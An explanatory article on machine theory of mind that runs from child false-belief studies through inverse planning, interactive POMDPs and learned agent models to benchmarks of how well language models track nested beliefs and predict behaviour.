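# AI agents that model each other's perspectives: how they decide and how their errors spread

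## What it means for agents to model each other

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. People, chess programs and warehouse robots are all agents. A language-model agent is software that uses a large language model to choose its actions. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text. The agent reads a description of its situation, picks an action such as running a search or making an offer, and often exchanges messages with other agents. A multi-agent system is a setting in which several agents act and each one's actions change the situation the others face, as with traffic at a junction.

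Agents can share a setting without considering each other's minds. A driver may only have noticed that a certain blue van pulls out at eight every morning. She is modelling the van driver's mind if she supposes that he is late, has not seen her and believes the road is clear. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker infers that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and have to be inferred, and because the inferred states can be used to predict what others will do.

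The concept is still not precisely defined. *Extending the Theory of Mind Framework to Embodied Artificial Agents* (Jach, 2024) reviewed 38 papers and found no agreement on whether the mental states it covers include emotions as well as beliefs and intentions. The concept is even less well defined for machines if *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) is right that researchers have built partial models without first defining what they were modelling. When the agent is software, "believes" and "wants" are shorthand for holding an estimate or objective that steers what the program does, and they imply nothing about experience.

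### What another sees, and how it looks

Perspective-taking is the part of theory of mind that involves working out how a situation looks to another agent, given what that agent can see and know. *Taking Versus Confronting Visual Perspectives in Preschool Children* (Moll, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2012) describes two levels of perspective-taking, a division made by the developmental psychologist John Flavell. At Level 1, which children reach between about two and three years of age, a child understands that another person may not see what she sees, and so can hide a toy behind a screen. At Level 2, she understands that two people can see the same thing differently. In the standard test, a child and an adult sit across a table from each other, with a drawing of a turtle lying flat between them so that the child sees it right side up. When asked how the adult sees it, children of four and a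 half and older say "upside down", while younger ones mostly answer that the adult sees it as they do.

Adults also seem to handle the two levels differently. Surtees, Butterfill and Apperly (2011), in *Direct and indirect measures of Level-2 perspective-taking in children and adults*, showed 80 children and 20 adults a cartoon figure looking at a numeral from the opposite side of a table. The figure would see a 6 as a 9, but would still see an 8 as an 8. When participants had to report what the figure saw, they slowed down most when the two views differed, because their own view interfered. When they had to report only what they themselves saw, the figure's differing view made no detectable difference. In earlier Level 1 experiments with the same design, which used dots that the figure either could or could not see, the figure's irrelevant view did slow adults down. The natural reading is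 that people track what others can see more or less automatically, but work out how it looks to them only when they have a reason to. The evidence for this reading is weaker because it rests partly on the absence of an effect.

Moll and colleagues worked with three-year-olds who had just passed a Level 2 test. In the test, an adult looked at one of two blue objects through a yellow filter, which made it look green to her, and asked for "the green one"; the children handed over the right object. The experimenters then put a blue picture behind the filter and asked the same children what colour it looked to them and what colour it looked to the adult. Three of the 27 children got both answers right. The earlier game may have confused some of them, but a follow-up in which other three-year-olds could answer by pointing gave the same result. Moll and colleagues concluded that young children can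 take a perspective before they can confront it with their own. An agent may therefore act correctly on another's point of view without being able to compare it with its own and see that the two conflict.

### The false-belief test

Premack and Woodruff tested a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah. She watched short films of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, and after each one she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, with all three errors on a single problem. Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that she credited the actor with a purpose and with knowledge of how to achieve it. They acknowledged that she might instead have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or choosing what she would have done in the actor's place, which they called the empathy view. They proposed to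 separate empathy from a fuller theory of mind by changing the actor. If Sarah made the same choices whoever was in the film, she was basing her predictions on what she would do herself.

Any test of this sort faces a deeper difficulty. As Bloom and German (2000) put it, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others, one individual can often predict another simply by looking at the world. If the chocolate is in the basket and somebody is looking for food, an observer can make a good guess that they will go to the basket without considering their beliefs. Predictions based on the other's belief and predictions based on reality differ only when that belief is false.

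In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested whether children can distinguish what is true from what someone else believes. The best-known version of their experiment, the Sally–Anne story, followed two years later. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket. A child who says "the box" has answered with the marble's actual location. To say "the basket", the child must keep track of both the true location and Sally's outdated belief about it, and base the prediction on her belief.

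Wimmer and Perner gave children two stories of this kind. According to their abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of this, since four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases. Later research has found that children everywhere go from consistently wrong to consistently right answers, usually in the preschool years. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats claims that infants understand false beliefs as contentious, and similar claims about apes as doubtful.

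When a test story gives a character a false belief, a subject can't answer correctly just by reporting the true state of the world. But a subject who has met the story often enough can still finish it from familiarity, the other shortcut that worried Premack and Woodruff.

### The ladder of orders

The child watching Sally thinks about her, but Sally does not think about the child. When two people think about each other, the layers of thought can continue indefinitely. *The Role of Mutual Knowledge in the Development of Perspective Taking* (Newman, 1986) illustrates this with Ernie and Bert. Ernie can think about Bert, about Bert thinking about Ernie, about Bert thinking about Ernie thinking about Bert, and so on. The order of theory of mind is the number of these layers that an agent uses.

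Suppose that a choir has moved its practice from six o'clock to seven, and that Ruth has read the notice on the door. At order 0 she has her own belief about the time, and she knows from past weeks that Karl turns up at ten to six. She can predict him from that record, as Jach notes of zero-order agents in general, without any idea of what he thinks. At order 1 she asks what Karl believes. He was away last week and probably still believes six, so she had better ring him. At order 2 she asks what Karl believes that she believes. Perhaps he has read the notice too and supposes that she has missed it, in which case he will ring her and she can leave the phone alone. (If Karl reasons in the same way, neither rings.)

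The order of a belief is easy to confuse with the order of theory of mind needed to hold it, which is one lower. Researchers call a belief about the world a first-order belief, and a belief about what someone else believes a second-order belief. Ruth's belief that Karl believes six o'clock is thus a second-order belief, but she needs only order 1 theory of mind to have it. In the harder version of the Sally–Anne story, Sally peeps through the keyhole and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne does not notice her watching. The child is asked where Anne thinks Sally will look. The correct answer is the basket, although Sally will in fact go to the box. To answer correctly, the child has to represent Anne's second-order belief, which takes order 2 theory of mind, and children usually succeed only from about the age of six.

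Estimates vary for how deeply people reason about each other's thoughts. Premack and Woodruff thought that about four embedded steps were enough to make people uncomfortable, while Jach cites a much lower estimate, an average of 1.6 levels. The figures need not conflict, since people may be able to follow a longer chain when someone spells it out than they would reason through unprompted.

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose Ruth texts Karl that practice is at seven. Once he reads the text they both know the time, but Ruth doesn't know that he has read it. When she gets his reply, she knows that he knows, but he can't be sure the reply arrived. Each further message adds a level of knowledge but leaves its sender with the same doubt, so no finite exchange of unreliable messages can make the time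 common knowledge. The conductor can make it common knowledge by announcing it to the whole choir, because everyone hears the announcement and sees everyone else hear it. Without such a public event, everyone in a group may know a fact and still act as though nobody did.

### Three uses of a model, and a choice that filters itself

After practice, Ruth and Karl will eat at either a pizzeria or a noodle bar. Ruth can use her model of Karl in several ways. She can predict where he will go so that she can meet him there. She can learn from his choice. He lives next door to the noodle bar, so if he avoids it, he may know of a problem with its kitchen. She can also give weight to what she thinks he wants, and choose noodles for his sake even though she would rather have pizza.

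Predicting another agent's action, treating its choice as evidence, and giving weight to its wishes require different things from a model. To predict what Karl will do, Ruth only needs to get his action right, even if she is wrong about his reasons. To treat his choice as evidence, she must know why he made it and what he had seen beforehand. To give weight to his wishes, she must know what he wants and decide how much it should count. An accurate model doesn't settle how much, since a swindler may know exactly what his victim wants and give it no weight. Errors arise when an agent assumes that a model good enough for one use is good enough for another. If Karl says "noodles" only because he thinks Ruth would like them, she may correctly predict that he will go to the noodle restaurant, but she would be wrong to take his answer as evidence that the food is good or that he wants it.

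In a mutually filtered decision, each agent adjusts its choice to its model of the others while the others do the same. An agent's private judgement is what it concludes alone, and its public decision is what it says or does after taking the others into account. Suppose that Ruth and Karl both privately prefer pizza, but their phones are dead and each must choose where to go without asking the other. Company is worth 2 points to each of them, and pizza is worth 1 point more than noodles. If Ruth thinks that Karl will be at the noodle bar with probability *p*, going there is worth 2*p* to her on average, and going to the pizzeria is worth 2(1 − *p*) + 1. The noodle bar is therefore her best response, the action that does best given her prediction, whenever *p* is above three quarters, and the same calculation applies to Karl.

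Now suppose each remembers the other praising the noodles last month, though only out of politeness, and is 90% sure of finding the other at the noodle bar. Both go there, so both predictions are correct, but each gets 2 points instead of the 3 they would each have got at the pizzeria.

Predicting someone who is also predicting you differs from ordinary prediction. If Ruth forecasts rain and takes an umbrella, her forecast doesn't affect the rain, and the weather will show her whether she was right. Karl, however, chooses where to eat by predicting where Ruth will go, so there is no settled fact for her to discover. They could both end up at the pizzeria or both at the noodle bar, depending on where each expects the other to go, and either outcome would confirm the expectations that led to it. If Ruth finds Karl at the noodle bar, she sees what she would have seen if he loved noodles, even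 if he came only because he expected her there. The outcome therefore gives her no reason to correct her model of his tastes.

It would not be enough for each to learn what the other likes, either. Ruth may know that Karl prefers pizza but still believe that he thinks she is set on noodles. She will then expect him at the noodle bar and go there herself. If Karl makes the same mistake, they will both end up there again, this time because each is wrong about what the other believes, not what the other likes. A closely related problem in larger groups is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members privately reject a view but go along with it because they wrongly think that the others hold it.

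The question now matters in practice because developers run language-model agents in groups, where one may plan, others carry out the parts, and several may review or vote on the result. An agent that reads the other agents' messages before it answers can adjust its answer in light of them. Cuzzolin gives two reasons for wanting machines to have a theory of mind: they could explain other agents' behaviour as well as predict it, and they might cope with rare situations, for which past behaviour is a poor guide. He also proposes that a machine with no evidence about another agent should start by simulating it with its own reasoning, which turns Premack and Woodruff's empathy view into a design rule. This may well give a good first guess between copies of one language model, provided that they have seen the same things. When they have not, or when the other agent is a different model or a person,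 the machine mistakes its own view for the other's, as does the child who says that Sally will look in the box.

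## How an agent infers what another agent believes and wants

An observer must infer another agent's beliefs and desires from its behaviour. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of belief and desire. If Karl walks past the pizzeria, he may dislike pizza, or he may want pizza but think the place is shut. Every method of inference therefore relies on something beyond the record, such as experience with many similar agents or an assumption about how agents choose. The inference goes wrong when that experience or assumption does not fit the agent being observed.

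### Running a planner backwards

A planner takes a goal and a belief about its surroundings and works out what to do. Bayesian inverse planning works backward from an agent's action to infer which goal and belief would have led a fairly sensible planner to take it. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) traces the idea to work by Verma and Rao in 2005 and by Baker and colleagues from 2009 on.

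The observer starts with a list of possible goals, a prior probability for each, and a description of what the agent can see and do. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives the calculation in a standard form. For each goal, the observer works out how much the best plan would cost if it began with each available action. It then assumes that the agent picks an action with probability proportional to

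exp(−β × cost of the best plan that begins with that action).

β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it takes the best action almost every time. Which action is best depends on what the agent believes about the world, so a man who thinks the pizzeria is shut sees nothing to gain by walking there. The observer then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior for each goal by the probability of the observed actions under that goal, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the observer is also unsure of the agent's beliefs, it does the same for each combination of goal and belief.

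Suppose that Ruth watches Karl leave choir practice. The pizzeria is to the left and the noodle bar is to the right, and Ruth gives each a probability of 0.5 of being his goal. A step towards the one he wants is worth 1 more to him than a step away from it. With β = 1, Ruth expects him to step towards his goal with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or 0.73, and away from it with probability 0.27. He steps left, and her probability that he wants the pizzeria rises to 0.73. Each step to the left multiplies the odds in favour of the pizzeria by *e*, about 2.7, so after two steps the probability is 0.88.

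Now suppose that Ruth wrongly sets β at 3. She thinks Karl would step the wrong way only 5% of the time, so each step multiplies the odds by about 20. Her belief reaches 0.95 after one step and 0.998 after two, which leaves a one in 400 chance that he wants noodles. If Karl is really an absent-minded walker with β = 1, that chance is still about one in eight, so overrating his rationality has made her overconfident.

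It can also make her favor the wrong goal. If Ruth had started out 90% sure that the goal was the noodle bar, two steps to the left should have raised the probability of the pizzeria to only 45%, but with β = 3 they would have raised it to 98%.

An observer can choose β by testing different values on past behaviour, as Doering and colleagues did when they built an inverse planner to compare with their own system. In their simulated town, walkers took nearly the shortest path to their goals, as the planner assumed, so the researchers treated its performance as an approximate upper limit. Outside such a simulation, someone has to specify the costs, the effects of actions and the way agents choose, and the inferences get worse the more real behaviour differs from that description.

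Some recent designs use a language model for part of this inference. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses one to estimate how likely each action is under each goal and belief, then selects the hypothesis with the highest accumulated likelihood. The designer doesn't have to write the choice rule by hand, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on how well the language model predicts what people do. Keeping only the best hypothesis also discards information about uncertainty. An observer that records only "pizzeria" after Karl's first step has no record of the 27% chance that this is wrong.

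### When the other agent has a model too

In the example, Karl doesn't take Ruth into account. When an observer's own actions matter to the agent it is watching, a fuller model is needed. The usual starting point is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of one agent acting when it can't fully observe its situation. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

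In the textbook example, a player faces two doors. She loses 100 points if she opens the door with a tiger behind it and gains 10 if she opens the other. She can give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, she is 85% sure that the tiger is there, and opening the right-hand door would lose her 6.5 points on average. A second growl from the left makes her 97% sure, and opening the right-hand door would then gain her 6.7 points on average.

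In the two-player version of the tiger problem, either player can listen or open a door, and the tiger is placed at random again whenever anyone opens one. Suppose the first player hears two growls from the same side. If the second player opened a door between them, the first growl no longer helps her locate the tiger, and she should be only 85% sure where it is. A plain POMDP can include him only as noise, a fixed chance that a door opens on any turn. If that chance is 20%, the two growls make her 95% sure whatever he did. This is slightly too low if he was listening. If he opened a door, it is too high, and she will open one herself when she should expect to lose by doing so.

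In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011, first published in 2005), Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi model the other agent instead of treating its actions as noise. In their interactive POMDP, an agent assigns probabilities to combinations of a world state and a model of the other agent. That model can be as simple as a fixed probability for each action. It can also represent the other agent as having beliefs and preferences and choosing rationally, in which case the other agent's beliefs may include a model of the first.

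After each turn, for every pair she considers possible, she works out what he would have done, how their actions would have changed the world, what he would have heard, and how that would have changed his beliefs. She then raises the probability of the pairs that fit what she herself heard. In the two-player game this includes the creak of a door, which is 90% reliable and helps her judge whether the first growl is still informative. Over many turns she also learns what sort of player he is, which an agent that treats him as fixed noise cannot do.

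If one agent's model of another includes the other's model of the first, the beliefs can nest forever, and a program can only approximate the answer. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore stop the nesting at a chosen level, which corresponds to the order of theory of mind. A level 0 agent treats others as noise, a level 1 agent models others as level 0 agents, and so on. If an agent considers *M* models at each level, planning at level *l* requires it to solve on the order of *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand planning problems, each hard on its own.

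An agent that stops at one level of modelling may fail to predict an opponent who reasons at a higher level. Adding levels does not solve this, because a perfectly rational agent would have to model others who are fully modelling it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the impossibility of doing so to the halting problem, which shows that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop.

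Approximations remove only part of the computational burden. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, had the agent track a random sample of beliefs at each level. Sampling makes beliefs easier to store and update, but it doesn't reduce the huge number of possible plans. Another method addresses the growth of plans over time, but *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) notes that that method's beliefs grow exponentially with the number of turns the other agent plans ahead.

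Nested models have become easier to write down. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes memo, a small programming language with statements for what an agent thinks and observes. In one example, Zoe meets Ali at a bar and infers that he probably works nearby. The next day she looks for him at another bar close to where she thinks he works. A few lines of memo can express both her inference and the choice she bases on it. The programmer still has to supply the assumption that people drink near their offices.

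### Learning from many agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduces ToMnet, a neural network that learns how agents behave without a hand-written account of how they choose. The agents are artificial and move around small grids of walls and coloured objects. ToMnet predicts what an agent will do next from recordings of that agent's earlier episodes and, usually, the start of the current one.

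ToMnet has three parts. A character network turns the earlier episodes into a short list of numbers that summarises what the agent is like. A mental-state network uses that summary and the current episode to produce a second list, which represents the agent's present state of mind. A prediction network combines both lists with the current layout of the grid to give probabilities for the agent's next step, the object it will take and the squares it will visit. Training adjusts all three networks together to improve these predictions, without using labels for what any agent wants.

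In one experiment, most of the agents had a favourite object, but a fifth of them received a large penalty for every move and mostly took whatever was nearest. A single recording could be enough for ToMnet to distinguish the two groups. If an agent had travelled far to reach an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek that object again from any starting point. If the agent had taken the closest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would again take whichever was closest.

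Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a version of the Sally–Anne test. An agent with a small field of view saw its favourite object, then had to move away to another square. If the objects swapped places while the agent was too far away to see, it turned back towards the old location. ToMnet could see the whole grid but still predicted that the agent would go to the old location. It made similar predictions even when its training included no swaps. However, it did not find a sharp limit to what the agents could see, and it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect them.

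ToMnet's predictions depend on the agents in its training set. When it learned from agents that nearly always made the same move, it predicted more erratic agents less well than a version trained on erratic ones. Training on both kinds solved this, but only because the researchers knew which kinds to include.

ToMnet's lists of numbers are also not explicit statements of what an agent believes, so Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports. They doubted that this would scale, because it requires access to other agents' beliefs, which an observer normally lacks. The reports also did not guide the agents' actions. A report and an action came from the same internal state, so predicting the report correctly doesn't show that ToMnet had identified the cause of the action.

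Doering and colleagues' network represents beliefs and desires separately. Their simulated town has 24 destinations in six categories. Every walker has lasting preferences and may wrongly believe that some destinations are closed. The network estimates preferences from ten of the walker's other trips, and estimates beliefs by comparing those trips with five recent ones. A walker who usually visits a place but has not done so lately may think it is closed. The part of the network that predicts the destination receives only these estimates and the current walk. A researcher can therefore change an estimate and see how the prediction changes, which ToMnet's design does not directly allow.

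When Doering and colleagues replaced a walker's estimated preferences with a preference for another kind of activity, the predicted destinations shifted to places suited to that activity. When they marked a place as closed in the estimated beliefs, its predicted probability fell, though they describe the effect as complex. The network had learned from the true beliefs and preferences, which the simulator supplied but records of real people don't contain. Real people can also tire of a restaurant, but preferences in the simulation never change, so only a belief or chance can explain why someone there stops visiting a place.

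### Hypotheses in words

A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about why people act as they do, and it can state a guess about another agent in a sentence. In *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide current methods into those that prompt a language model to reason about others and those that build an explicit model and run inference on it. They see a trend towards combining the two.

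*Mind the Perspective* (2026) presents REC-ToM, which structures a language model's reasoning about a question by building one character's view of events inside another's. In one version of the Sally–Anne story, Sally secretly watches through the keyhole as Anne moves the marble out of the basket, and the model is asked where Anne thinks Sally will look. The method would first keep only the events Anne knows about, which removes Sally's peeping. From those, it would keep only what Sally saw, which removes the moving of the marble. The marble is still in the basket in the remaining story, so the model can answer the question about nested beliefs by saying where the marble is. The method treats anything missing from the final view as false, so it can go wrong when a story leaves out something a character would know.

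In a game with repeated encounters, an agent can test its guesses about the other player. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes such an agent, built from GPT-4. The language model uses a memory of past observations, actions and rewards to write a hypothesis about the other player's strategy, such as "the opponent is countering my last move". The agent keeps up to five of the best earlier hypotheses and uses each to predict what the opponent will do next.

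After the encounter, a hypothesis earns a reward *r* of 1 if its prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Its value *V* then moves three tenths of the way towards that reward:

new *V* = *V* + 0.3 × (*r* − *V*).

Once a hypothesis's score passes 0.7, the agent treats it as validated and bases its plans on it. A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to pass, reaching 0.76. A single wrong prediction then drops it to 0.23, and the agent goes back to generating and testing alternatives. If no hypothesis has passed the threshold, the agent plans with its latest guess.

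Cross and colleagues tested the agent in Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent games, with five episodes for each opponent or group of opponents. In a two-player game based on rock, paper, scissors, it had the highest average reward against all nine opponents. Against one that always played scissors, it averaged 63.8, compared with 31.0 for the next best agent. Against one that always countered its last move, its lead was only 23.2 to 21.1, well within measurement error. In a shared kitchen, it scored 628 with a skilled partner, compared with 403 for the next best agent. With an unhelpful partner, its lead shrank to 427 to 398.

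Cross and colleagues claim in their list of contributions that their agent beat its rivals in every environment, but their results table shows an exception. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, a reinforcement-learning system called OPRE scored higher against eight of the ten opponents, though by only about a point against two of them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that OPRE did best in this game. They suggest that fixed strategies can do well in it without identifying the opponent, and that their agent wasted time walking to distant resources. The agent's hypotheses about its opponents were often good, so better inference did not guarantee a better score.

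When the researchers removed the steps that scored and refined hypotheses, rewards fell in the rock, paper, scissors game. GPT-4 could identify the right strategy by reasoning alone only some of the time. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4, so these results are better evidence that testing hypotheses helps than of how well current agents would play.

The scoring rewards correct predictions whatever the reason for them. If the agent keeps playing rock, an opponent that always plays paper and one that counters the agent's last move behave identically, so both hypotheses earn the same score until the agent plays something else. In one run that Cross and colleagues print, the opponent was countering each move, but the agent at first favoured the hypothesis that it preferred paper. The correct hypothesis was validated only by the fourteenth encounter.

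### The cost of modelling everyone

Hypothetical Minds keeps a separate set of hypotheses for each other player. If every agent in a group of *n* models each of the others, the group needs *n*(*n* − 1) first-order models. At order 2, each agent also models what each of the others thinks about its own *n* − 1 counterparts, which multiplies the number by *n* − 1 again. At order *k* there are *n*(*n* − 1)ᵏ chains of the form "Ruth thinks that Karl thinks that...". Ten agents need 90 at order 1, 810 at order 2 and 7,290 at order 3, or 729 per agent at order 3.

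No practical system keeps all of these models, so designers look for ways to use fewer. One is to assume that everyone belongs to one of a few types and infer only each agent's type. This fails when someone fits none of them, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed types. Suppose that Ruth recognises only pizza lovers, who choose pizza 90% of the time, and noodle lovers, who choose it 10% of the time. Karl chooses it 60% of the time. After twenty evenings, twelve with pizza and eight with noodles, Ruth is more than 99.9% sure that he is a pizza lover, and expects pizza far too often. Adding what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call a no-information model, which gives every action the same probability, would help. Karl's twenty choices are about 340 times more likely under that model than under the pizza-lover model.

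An agent can also model all the others as one average agent. It then needs only one model, however large the group, but it loses the differences between members. In one of the eight-player games in Hypothetical Minds, two thirds of the opponents play rock and the rest play scissors. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, an agent that knows only this average can expect a third of a point per encounter by playing either paper or rock, but it could win every time if it could tell the opponents apart and prepare for each. Overlooking these differences can hurt even an agent that tracks individuals. In a similar game where most opponents played scissors, the minority exploited Hypothetical Minds so badly in one episode that its average reward fell below zero.

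The remaining shortcut is for the observer to use itself as the template for the other agent, so it needs no new model. Cuzzolin recommends this for unfamiliar agents. Inverse planning already contains a version of this shortcut, since *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* describes the method as the observer inverting its own way of choosing actions.

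Self-projection can go wrong even when the agent has the other's beliefs and desires right, because the other may reason differently. A careful planner that expects the same care from Karl will read too much into his first two steps, as Ruth did when she set β at 3. Cuzzolin also wants models to be updated continually with experience, which would correct the mistake if Karl's later behaviour showed how he differs. Until then, an agent that models nine others on itself will tend to make the same mistake about all nine, so its errors will not cancel out when it predicts the group's behaviour.

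## How accurately language models track other minds

In most tests of theory of mind, a language model reads a short story and answers a question about what one of the characters believes. The strongest models now pass the basic false-belief test almost without error. They do much worse when a question nests several beliefs, or when they have to use a belief to predict or choose an action.

### The dispute over false-belief stories

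In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that large language models could pass false-belief tests. To rule out memorised answers, he asked an assistant who did not know his hypothesis to write 40 new tasks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of training.

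In one classic story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". A woman who has never looked inside reads the label, so she believes that the bag holds chocolate. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent. The woman could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag held chocolate. Ullman argued that failures like this should count for more than a high average score. A model would fail in this way if it were completing a familiar story rather than working out what the woman could see.

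*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight altered scenarios that one older model failed. We can't estimate how often a model fails from eight hand-picked cases, but they are enough to show that this one could pass the original story without taking account of what the character saw.

In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared models with adults on a wider set of tests. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was comparable to adults on some of these tests, including false belief and irony. But the survey also lists several benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 on which most models did clearly worse than people. One of these, FANToM, uses conversations among several speakers.

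Newer models have largely overcome the basic failure. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), five OpenAI models estimated how likely a character was to look for an object in each of several containers. She believed it was in the blue container, but it was really in the red one. GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100% in every condition, even at its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-4o-mini gave it only 12–35% and spread the rest across the other containers, as if the question had been where the object might be. GPT-5 showed no sign of the "curse of knowledge" that people tend to show in such tasks, in which what they know influences their estimate of what someone else believes.

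### Deeper nesting, and shortcuts that hide it

Nguyen also cites a 2024 study by Street and colleagues in which language models outperformed people at sixth-order theory of mind. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) questions what such results measure, pointing out that a question can contain many layers of "thinks that" and still be easy.

Suppose Amy and Ben both see someone put a cake in the fridge, and each sees the other watching. Amy later moves the cake to a tin while Ben is out. Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is? She knows it is in the tin because she moved it, but she thinks Ben believes it is in the fridge because she saw him watch it being put there. If Ben had openly watched her move the cake, both beliefs would come from that one event, and anyone who knew where the cake was could answer the question.

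You and colleagues turn this into a measure that they call effective order. For a question with *k* layers, they take the first layer, then the first two, and so on up to all *k*. For each of these they find the latest event *s* that settles the answer. The effective order *r* is the number of different events on the resulting list:

*r* = |{*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ}| ≤ *k*.

The cake question has an effective order of 2 in the first version and 1 in the second, although its wording is the same in both.

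They then audited existing benchmarks. Only three of the 120 four-layer questions in Hi-ToM, from 2023, have an effective order of 4. In 85% of the 120, the right answer is also the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's real location. The test that Street and colleagues used counts the person answering as one of its levels, and You and colleagues found no item in it with an effective order above 3. A language model labelled the items in that test, so the exact figure is less certain, but the claim of superhuman sixth-order reasoning still looks much weaker.

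You et al. wrote their own benchmark, HopToM, in which every main question has full effective order. It contains 100 interactions, each written once as a story and once as a dialogue. Some depend on perspective-taking in the narrow sense, because a character is in the room but not paying attention, watches in secret, or misreads what she sees. The table gives the models' accuracy when they answered without working through the problem first.

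| Model | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% |

Even at order 1, three of these models were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Passing the Sally–Anne test evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can follow one person's belief through a busier story. Reasoning before answering helped a great deal, raising average accuracy at order 4 to about 60%. People also struggled, getting a third of the questions right overall and about 9% at orders 4 and 5, though they answered questions about only three stories and could not reread them.

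REC-ToM, the method that builds one character's view inside another's, did no better overall on the HopToM stories than a plain instruction to think step by step (both averaged about 55%), though it was somewhat ahead at orders 4 and 5. A method by You and colleagues did better by splitting the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model reads the story once and writes down who learned what and who knew that they had learned it, and the program then looks up the answer. This reached 70% at order 4 without extended reasoning and 83% with it. When the researchers gave the program correct records for a sample of 90 questions, it answered all of them correctly, compared with 73% when a model had written the records. The errors in that sample therefore came from the model's mistakes in working out who had access to what.

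### From a belief to the behaviour that follows

A model that can state a character's belief may still fail to use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories, each followed by three questions. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier.

The first question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould. She isn't, because nobody can see through the can. The second is whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and the answer is that she will pay. The last question adds that she paid and is about whether this was reasonable, which it was, given what she knew. The story never mentions seeing, knowing or believing, so the model has to infer that the can hides the mould. Gu and colleagues kept a story only if all three human annotators approved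 every part, which left fewer than a third of the 3,600 that language models had drafted.

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for six of the 21 models:

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
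| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Llama-3.1-405B correctly identified what the character knew in almost every story, but wrongly predicted what the character would do nine times out of ten. Guessing would have scored higher, so the model was answering as though Mary knew about the mould. The judgement question is open to some dispute, since "reasonable" could mean sensible given all the facts. The behaviour question doesn't have that ambiguity, and GPT-5 still got it wrong more than a third of the time. GPT-5 is the newest model in the set but no longer a leading one, so the size of the gap in current systems is uncertain.

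Asking the models to think step by step closed only part of the gap. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It never took into account that the neighbour could not know about the snake.

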